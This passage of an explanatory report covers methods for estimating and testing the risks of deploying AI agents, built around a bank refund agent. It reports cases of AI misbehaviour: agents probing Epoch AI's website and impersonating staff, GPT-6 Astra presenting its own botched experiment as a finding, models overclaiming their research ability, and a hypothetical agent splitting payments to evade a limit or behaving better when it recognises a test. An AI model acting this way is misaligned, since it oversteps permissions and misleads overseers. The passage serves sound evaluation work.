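Nearly all of the 28% comes from employees without the filter, so the estimate depends mostly on how widely firms have adopted it, which the study did not measure. Emails that get past the filter may also be unusually convincing, in which case 54% is too low for them.

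Jackson and colleagues built their network as an illustration. They did not ask experts to supply its probabilities or calculate a risk. They found plenty of published information but no standard method for turning an evaluation result into a probability. Their paper is therefore better evidence that a network can organise the problem than that anyone can yet estimate its probabilities reliably.

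### Simulating a year of losses

Banks have long had to estimate operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events such as fraud. One common method is to simulate many possible years. For each year, a program draws the number of loss events from a frequency distribution, draws the size of each event from a severity distribution, and adds up the losses. The average annual total is the expected loss, and the share of years in which the total exceeds a given limit is the probability of exceeding that limit. Analysts use much the same method for cyber risk.

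Suppose the bank simulates 10,000 years. Ordinary errors, at 0.1% of requests, cost about $200,000 in every one of them, give or take a few thousand dollars. About 500 of the years also include the large fraud and cost $8.2 million in total. The average is

(0.95 × $200,000) + (0.05 × $8,200,000) = $600,000.

This is above the bank's $500,000 limit on expected loss. The 5% chance of losing more than $5 million is also above its 1% limit, so the agent fails both tests.

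In each simulated year, the bank loses either about $200,000 or about $8.2 million, and neither is close to the expected loss of $600,000, so the bank needs its second threshold. The spread of possible fraud losses also matters. If half of such frauds took $2 million and the other half $14 million, the expected loss would be unchanged, but the chance of losing more than $5 million would halve to 2.5%.

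### A published model of ransomware attacks

SaferAI's method combines all these techniques. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to the nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they estimated the yearly damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

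The kind they documented in the most detail is ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are gangs of about ten people with around $1 million. They break in through flaws in public-facing software, lock the victim's files and threaten to publish stolen data. The table gives some of the inputs for a world in which AI is of no real help to the gangs. The low and high values are meant to leave a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

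| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of then running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of then gaining high-level access | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that the victim pays after a successful attack | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Nobody has counted the gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimated the number. They assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right kind. They then assumed that 40% of the gangs target companies of this size, that 40% of those both lock and steal data, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. Other plausible percentages gave the low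 value of 1 and the high value of 40.

The most likely values imply 2,000 attempts a year, the two low values imply 75, and the two high values imply 20,000. The two inputs are unlikely to both be extreme, so the team ran a simulation instead of multiplying the extremes.

To estimate how AI changes the inputs, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts considered AI systems of increasing ability, each defined by the hardest task it could solve on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. A typical question was how likely a gang would be to develop a certain kind of malicious software if it had full access to an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between, a format meant to reduce overconfidence. They answered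 alone, discussed their disagreements in an online workshop, and then answered alone again.

With ten inputs and five levels of ability, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates per round. The process takes weeks or months, so the experts covered only the ransomware case. For the other eight cases, the team used a language model playing five invented security specialists. The team also ran the model on the ransomware case to compare its answers with the experts'.

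The final simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats. This preserves the experts' large disagreements. They differed much more over quantities, such as the number of gangs, than over probabilities, and the gap widened as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the starting figure, apparently having overlooked it. A few very high estimates raised the average risk so much that more than three-quarters of the simulated results fell below it.

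The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the experts' estimate of how much AI increased total risk was more than ten times the language model's. This casts doubt on the results for the eight kinds of attack that no human expert estimated.

With the best AI of autumn 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine cases. It was higher again for an AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks, which is probably the more relevant case now. Estimated risk fell in the other two cases, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates and so cut off some of the highest values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers could get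 around any safeguards and that defenders would not adapt, which would overstate the risk. They also acknowledge that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly.

### The objection of false precision

A critic could object that the bank's 5% is three guesses multiplied together, though it looks like a measurement. If each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40%. Multiplication also makes the estimate easy to manipulate. Staff who wanted to launch the agent could lower the guesses from 50%, 25% and 40% to 40%, 20% and 30%. Each change would look reasonable on its own, but together they would cut the estimated chance of the fraud by more than half, to 2.4%.

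A firm that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to launch, and its decision then rests on an unstated guess that nobody can check. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is very hard to prove wrong. If analysts instead predict a tenfold increase and yearly losses stay flat, they have to revise their model.

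Outsiders can also check the reasoning behind published numbers. In the ransomware model, multiplying the most likely values for the nine technical steps gives a success rate of about 6%. But Murray and colleagues assumed a rate of about 10% when they used past successes to estimate how often gangs attack. At 6%, that calculation would give about 550 attempts per gang instead of 350. Nobody could have found this difference if the team had only rated the risk "high", though it is small beside the model's other uncertainties.

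Checking against experience works much less well for rare events. If the bank's 5% estimate is right, it has a 95% chance of getting through the first year without a large fraud. If the true figure is 10%, the chance is still 90%, so the bank learns almost nothing from a quiet year about which figure is correct. It can learn more by checking the separate steps. It can count serious attempts, pay testers to look for tricks, and submit fake claims to see how long its staff take to notice.

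Firms can test their reviewers too. The SaferAI team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person and three errors, and it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

Jackson and colleagues recommend ranges of probability over single figures to guard against overconfidence. A range also lets a firm see whether its uncertainty affects the decision. The bank would exceed its limit on expected loss if the yearly chance of the $8 million fraud were above 3.75%, and its limit on disasters if the chance were above 1%. The bank does not need to settle whether the chance is 5% or 8%, because the agent fails both tests either way. To launch the agent as it stands, the bank would need good evidence that its estimate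 is at least five times too high.

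## Testing what the model can do and how it behaves

The bank's estimate of a 5% chance of a large fraud relies on guesses. Testing the model can replace some of them with measurements if the bank designs each test to measure a number it needs for the estimate.

### Planning and running the tests

A firm should start from its scenarios and pick out the steps that a test could measure. Under the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), developers likewise write scenarios for each systemic risk, then evaluate the model as part of analysing that risk.

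| What the bank needs to know | Present estimate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent wrongly pays a refund | 0.5% of requests | Past requests with known correct outcomes |
| How many wrong payments the automatic check stops | Four in five | Wrong payments sent through the payment software |
| Whether a criminal group could find a trick that works | 25% | Hired testers attack the agent |
| Whether staff would miss the fraud until losses were large | 40% | Fake claims submitted without warning |

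The bank also estimated a 50% chance that a group would make a serious attempt. That estimate has to come from crime reports and other banks' experience, because it can't be checked by testing the agent.

The bank then writes down what counts as a pass. Its limit is 0.1% wrong payments with safeguards on, but it has not defined a wrong payment. For example, it has to decide whether to count a refund that the rules forbid but any manager would have approved. If staff decide such cases after seeing the results, they can favour the agent. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are meant to, recommends first defining what a test is meant to measure and then measuring only that. If half of the bank's test receipts were blurred photographs, the score would partly measure how well the agent reads images, which would be a fault in the test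 unless customers also send blurred photographs.

Next, the bank chooses what to test. Ziosi and colleagues note that organisations following NIST's risk management framework should specify a system's purpose, its particular features, the people it affects and the setting. For each test, the bank should also record the model version, its instructions, the software it can use, its permissions and its safeguards. The bank needs to test the system without the automatic check to estimate inherent risk, and with it to estimate residual risk.

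Then comes elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers rewrite the instructions, add tools, allow more time for reasoning and let the model try again. They should do this on separate practice tasks, or they will end up fitting the set-up to the test. The number of attempts can matter a great deal. If a trick works on the agent 2% of the time, a fraudster who can try it 50 times succeeds at least once with probability

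1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> = 64%,

assuming each attempt is independent. A test that tried the trick once would probably miss it.

Testers then run the tests, keep complete logs and grade the results, ideally without knowing which version of the system produced each one. Finally, outsiders should rerun some of the firm's tests to see whether they get the same figures, and add tests of their own, because an exact repeat would reproduce any mistake in the questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a free program called Inspect for writing and running evaluations, so outsiders can run the same code as the firm instead of working from a description.

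Outside testers also need an environment cut off from real systems. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the organisation's site and impersonated staff. This happened during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data.

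### Ability and behaviour

Suppose the bank stops the agent from paying more than $50 on its own. The agent might get around this limit by splitting a $500 refund into ten payments. Testers use a capability test to find out whether it can do this, telling it to try and giving it all the help they can. To find out whether it would do this without being told to, they use a propensity test, in which they give it its ordinary instructions and a customer who pleads for the full $500, and count how often it splits the payment.

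If an agent can't split payments under any instructions, testers don't need to check whether it tends to. If it can, the capability result doesn't show whether it will do so once a year or whenever a customer sounds upset. Similarly, an agent may spot 99% of forged receipts when asked to look for them, but rarely look unless asked.

Misconduct can be so rare in ordinary use that testers look for it in situations likely to provoke it. OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks it had selected to induce bad behaviour. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but testers must convert the failure rate to a rate for ordinary use before including it in a risk estimate. If the agent splits payments in 5% of provocative cases, and one request in 1,000 is that provocative, the bank should expect it to happen in one request out of 20,000, or 50 times a year. Testers also have to assume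 that the model does not recognise the test and behave better because of it.

### Five kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The bank could give the agent thousands of old refund requests, compare its decisions with the right ones, and repeat this for every new version. This measures knowledge and single decisions well, but not what happens over a long conversation or when a mistake in one step affects the next. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies critical of benchmarks and objects to one-time tests, mostly of text, that ignore how models interact with people and other technical systems.

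In long agent tasks, testers give the model a goal, tools and hours or days to work, then judge what it produces. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a research paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A question set about machine learning could not have measured this. But long tasks are expensive, so testers run few of them, and an agent that fails alone might succeed with a little human help. Testers also have to check the work itself, because Owen and Bye conclude that AI can't yet automate AI R&D but will claim otherwise.

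In expert red-teaming, skilled people attack the system and adapt as they learn. This is the best way to find tricks that nobody had listed, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers would find them, and a team that finds nothing may have lacked time or skill. If the bank's hired team found no trick, the yearly chance of the large fraud would still be about 2.5%. If a test with fake claims then showed that staff would miss the fraud 15% of the time instead of 40%, the chance would fall to just under 1%, which is within the bank's limit, though neither test would be enough on its own.

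A controlled trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do. This test is the closest match to developers' thresholds for biological weapons, which concern help to novices. However, trials are slow, and their results may not apply to other people, models or tasks.

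Trials inside the intended product test the whole system together. For a month, the bank's agent could write a decision on every real request while staff, who can't see its decisions, decide what to pay. The bank would find requests its testers had never imagined and faults in the connection to its payment software, but it wouldn't learn how customers behave once they know a machine decides, or what fraudsters do after they have had time to study the agent.

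### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Language models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, including ones on planning and troubleshooting experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this ability helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

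The team randomly assigned 76 participants to have access to the internet without AI, and 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The trial therefore measured marginal risk, with the internet as its baseline. The team registered its main outcome in advance, and staff mixed the two groups' samples so that assessors could not tell which group a sample came from.

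The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. This result does not rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though this difference was not statistically significant either. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

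Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The upper end is useful to a developer because it is evidence against a very large effect from those models with those users.

Records of participants' activity help explain the gap between benchmark scores and lab results. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

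Applying the result to a model released in late 2026 would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues say it may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, because users are becoming more skilled and newer biology systems make fewer errors in analysing sequences. A developer can still use the trial to decide what to test next. If a new model gets right the sequences that the 2025 models got wrong, users face one less obstacle and the old result is much less reassuring. The result is more relevant if the new model still gets them wrong, though a more skilled user might work around the errors.

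The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. But a real group might have more than eight weeks and at least one trained member. The trial therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

A firm deploying a model usually wants to know whether it can do a particular job. Epoch AI has proposed testing AI on tasks that people in the organisation do regularly, and repeating the tests as models improve. In October 2026 it published results for six models on 11 of its own tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received a workspace, a Google account and about the same background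 information as a new employee, and had one attempt with no human help.

Epoch graded the output against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it.

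By November, the scores of newer models had diverged. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A bank choosing between these two leading models by their index scores would have had no reason to expect a 17-point gap. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

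An index can also hide differences between the benchmarks within it. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that it was three points behind on software engineering.

Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and a bank should not expect the same ranking on refunds. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 can usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing it makes sense for tracking what AI can't yet do, but it means the average understates how much of Epoch's work AI can handle. The bank can reuse the method more safely than the scores. It should also make some requirements compulsory instead of relying on an average, because a refund decision can be polite, prompt and well explained and still send the money to the wrong person.

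### How tests mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. One sign is a score that jumps when someone rewrites the instructions or adds a tool. Another is a large share of failures from problems such as wrongly formatted answers, refusals or runs that hit their limit. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their limit on text so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Human testers can make the same mistake, and can check for it by reading the failed runs and giving a second team a fixed budget to raise the score. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the model is more able than the result shows. METR found commitments to bring out a model's full capabilities in only seven of the twelve company policies it compared.

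Contamination has the opposite effect. If the training data included the test questions or their answers, the model may reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. It will then score higher on those questions than on new ones that are equally hard. The best check is to write new questions, keep them private and compare the model's scores on the two sets. The bank could use last month's requests, which are too recent to be in the training data.

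It is difficult to make the new questions as hard as the originals. Mantell and Stewart describe a test on *Slay the Spire*, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game that models know a lot about. To check for prior knowledge, Epoch also tested models on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel. But that setting is easier in the sequel, and top human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and about 95% in the sequel. The comparison suggests that the models were not relying on memory alone, but it can't show how much memory helped.

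The same game shows how quickly a test can become saturated, meaning too easy to show how much better one model is than another. In six months, the best models went from struggling at the basic difficulty to winning more than 90% of those games. At the hardest setting, the best model won only 20%. Scores on a saturated test cluster near the maximum, and testers can check for saturation by adding harder tasks. Saturation matters most when a developer uses a test to rule out a dangerous ability. A low score on an easy test is reassuring, but a perfect score shows only that the model's ability is at least as high as the test can measure.

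Some of a model's few remaining failures on a saturated test may be due to errors in the answer key. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, reports that OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra treats the retirement as the most visible case of wider problems with contamination and wrong answers, and proposes that nobody publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It would include audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A deploying firm can ask for the same records before it relies on a published score, but often it won't get them. Of the eight benchmarks that Epoch reviewed in October, it verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

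A test result can also be accurate but apply to a different system from the one the firm deploys. OpenAI ran its misconduct test on GPT-6 Astra with a generic set of computer tools, and without the automatic reviews and confirmation rules it normally adds to its products. This made the comparison with other companies' models fairer, and OpenAI reports that Astra did even better with the protections on. The deployed system can also be less safe than the tested one, as would happen if the bank tested its agent on typed messages and later let it read email attachments. The bank can check for such differences by comparing its written record of the tested set-up with the live one, line by line, and by running a fixed set of test requests through the live system after every change.

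Grading errors have a large effect when failures are rare. Suppose the agent makes 10 wrong payments in a test of 10,000 requests, exactly the 0.1% the bank allows, and the grader catches all 10 but also marks 0.5% of the correct decisions as errors. That adds about 50 false alarms, so the agent appears to fail in 0.6% of cases, six times the limit. A grader that misses half the errors would pass an agent that fails at twice the allowed rate. Disagreement between two graders working separately suggests grading errors. The bank should have people review every decision marked as an error and a random sample of the rest.

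Firms increasingly use AI to grade because tests produce more output than people can read. They can measure how much a grader misses by giving it work containing known errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) used a similar method to test automated checkers of policy research. The share of errors that the best models caught rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, but the 99% is for papers with a single error and does not measure false alarms. Letting a model grade itself would also be unwise, since Kelly Hong found in Epoch's study that models preferred their own output to better human work.

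Too little time before launch makes all these faults more likely. Signs of a rushed evaluation are that testers used an earlier version of the model, skipped planned tests, or stopped elicitation while scores were still rising. METR found that nine of the twelve policies specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models, but a schedule does not guarantee that testers have enough time. A firm can set a minimum number of working days for each test in the plan, counted from the day testers receive the final version, and list every test they did not finish.

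Some tests take too long to run between training and release. Two new models became available to participants during the eight-week laboratory trial, and the team published its results six months after the trial ended. A developer can run slow trials on its existing models and give those models the same quick tests it will later use on new ones. If a new model gets similar results on the quick tests, the slow trial is still useful evidence. If it does much better, the developer needs a new trial or a larger allowance for what it has not measured.

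## What a clean test result does and does not show

Suppose the bank runs 3,000 refund requests through the agent, with the automatic check switched on, and finds no wrong payments. The true error rate may still be above zero. An agent that errs on average once in 5,000 requests would complete a test of this size without a mistake more often than not.

### The rule of three

If the agent's true error rate is p, it handles one randomly chosen request correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The bank wants to know how high p could be before a clean result would be very surprising. Statisticians usually count a chance of 5% as very surprising, so the bank solves

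(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on an error rate at 3 divided by the number of clean tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound on the agent's error rate is 0.1%, which is the bank's criterion. The result is still consistent with up to 1,000 wrong payments in a million requests, at a cost of up to $200,000.

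Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says regulators require it. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how many patients they studied. For the bank, thoroughness depends mainly on how many wrong payments its grader misses.

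A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the bank's criterion, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without an error. The bank can give it a better chance by allowing some failures and running more tests.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
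|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 32% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% |

The first few failures sharply increase the number of tests needed to show that a failure rate is below any given threshold. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of automated control systems, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

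The bank has to choose a row of the table before it starts testing. If it plans 3,000 tests, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 4,740, an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Fixing the agent after a failure and rerunning the same requests is worse, because the bank has then fitted the agent to the test, so it needs new requests to test the fixed agent.

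The bank also has to decide whether its 0.1% criterion applies to the observed error rate or to the upper bound. If the agent makes 10 errors in 10,000 tests, its observed rate is 0.1%, but the upper bound is 0.17%. If the bank uses the observed rate, sampling error could let the agent pass with a true rate above 0.1%, which would use up part of the safety margin below the 0.25% limit.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not this particular agent. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% or more would make at least one mistake in about 95% of such tests. That doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the bank's agent is better than 0.1%, which also depends on what the bank had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose it thought the error rate was equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. The worse agent has a 5% chance of a clean result and the better one a 22% chance, so after 3,000 clean tests the probability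 that the bank has the worse agent is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.22) = 18%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to the public sets of harmful requests that developers use to test whether models refuse. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 requests. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of refusing them all. If an evaluator initially considers failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

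A model that fails 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of refusing all 520 test requests, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But the number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers say openly that clean results cannot rule them out, and state what other evidence they are relying on.

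### When the tests resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, but few testers come up with 3,000 distinct situations. The bank's testers might write 300, such as a customer who returns half an order, and word each one ten ways. If the agent handles one wording correctly, it will probably handle the other nine too, so those nine add less information than nine new situations would.

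Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains for students taught in the same group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The correlation is 0 if results for different wordings of one situation are no more alike than results for unrelated requests, and 1 if all ten wordings succeed or fail together. If we take 0.5 as an illustrative value, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The bank's 3,000 tests are then worth about 3,000 ÷ 5.5 = 545 independent ones, and the upper bound is 3 ÷ 545 = 0.55%. At that rate, the bank would make 5,500 wrong payments a year, more than twice the 2,500 that its limit on expected loss allows.

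Kaur considers this calculation a first approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from one situation to another. For the bank's test, this model gives an upper bound of about 0.34%. This is lower, but the agent still fails both the 0.25% limit and the 0.1% criterion.

The bank can't learn the correlation from a clean test, because without failures it can't see whether failures cluster. It could estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the agent that made mistakes, or assume a cautious value. In educational research, most such correlations are between 0 and 0.2. With a correlation of 0.1, the bank's upper bound would be 0.19%, which is below the 0.25% limit but above the 0.1% criterion.

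Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied these methods to language-model testing. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, observed that developers usually published scores without a margin of error, and explained how to calculate one, including for groups of related questions. The reading test DROP, for example, has several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this, the margin of error on an Anthropic model's score tripled, which is what one would expect from about a ninth as many independent questions.

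Another of Miller's examples, MGSM, is closer to the bank's design. It contains the same school mathematics questions in ten languages, and allowing for the repetition made the margin of error 1.9 times as large. That implies a correlation of about 0.28. If errors on refund requests were equally correlated, the bank's upper bound would be about 0.35%, though nobody has shown that they are.

Miller's basic formula does not work for a clean result. It estimates the margin of error from the variation between scores, so if every score is perfect, the margin comes out as zero. The bank should use the rule of three or an exact calculation instead. For ordinary scores, free software can now do much of the calculation. *evalci* (2026) describes one such program and notes that its statistical methods are decades old and that testers had lacked a standard tool.

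The bank could improve its test without making it longer. At a correlation of 0.5, writing 1,500 situations with two wordings each would lower the upper bound from 0.55% to 0.15%, and 3,000 different situations would lower it to 0.1%.

A firm should still try some rewordings, because wording can greatly affect the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

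Similar tests help when the bank compares two versions of the agent. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 tests of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 0.5% of the time and the other 1%. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. In Miller's worked example, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

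Firms that deploy a model can rarely make these corrections to the developer's published results. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the nine gave the information needed to allow for related tests. A bank that wants to rely on a supplier's clean result should therefore ask how many separate situations the supplier tested and how many times it tried each one.

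### Forecasting from a small test

A developer whose model will answer billions of requests can't test it on that many. The simplest forecast of failures after deployment multiplies the failure rate observed in testing by the expected number of requests, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. If testing produced no failures, this forecast is zero, however many requests the model will handle.

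Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test request's chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. This can reveal near misses, because the probability can differ greatly between requests even if none of them has yet produced a harmful answer.

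Models often have a chance of giving a harmful answer that a single test misses. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked 10,000 times each.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. As an invented example, suppose the bank estimates the chance of a wrong payment for each of 1,000 test requests. About one request in 100 has a chance of at least 1 in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>), and about one in 1,000 has a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 (10<sup>−3</sup>). When the number of requests rises tenfold, the exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. The method assumes that each further tenfold rise will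 shrink it by another quarter.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Forecast chance of a wrong payment on the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

The riskiest request in a year would have about a 5% chance of a wrong payment, fifty times the highest chance in the test.

In the actual method, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives reason to expect that the highest scores will fall roughly on a straight line for many kinds of data. They fit a line to these points and extend it to the number of requests they expect after deployment.

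Tests of the method used Anthropic models from 2024 and mainly involved requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When 900 requests were used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That share was 72% across all the sizes tested, and the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were very far out. About a third of the forecasts were too low, dangerously understating the risk. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

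Most of these forecasts estimated the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The bank still should not use such a forecast as a pass mark, because its margin of 2.5 would not cover a tenfold error. A forecast is more useful as a warning that failures may appear later, even after a clean test.

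Estimating the chance of a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered a model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 answers they could estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000. Their method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which the bank's supplier may not provide. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to get precise estimates that could go into the forecast.

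The forecast has since done badly on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

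The forecast depends on two conditions. The first is that the scores continue in a straight line beyond the range of the test. If they curve upwards there, the forecast will be too low, and the bank can't see the curve from its 1,000 requests. The second is that the test includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. Suppose one request in 10,000 arrives with a document containing hidden instructions. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none, while a year of a million requests would include about 100. With none in the test, the bank would be forecasting the danger of those 100 from requests that contain no hidden instructions.

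Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their rare failures follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. They have tested this only on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

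### What more tests cannot fix

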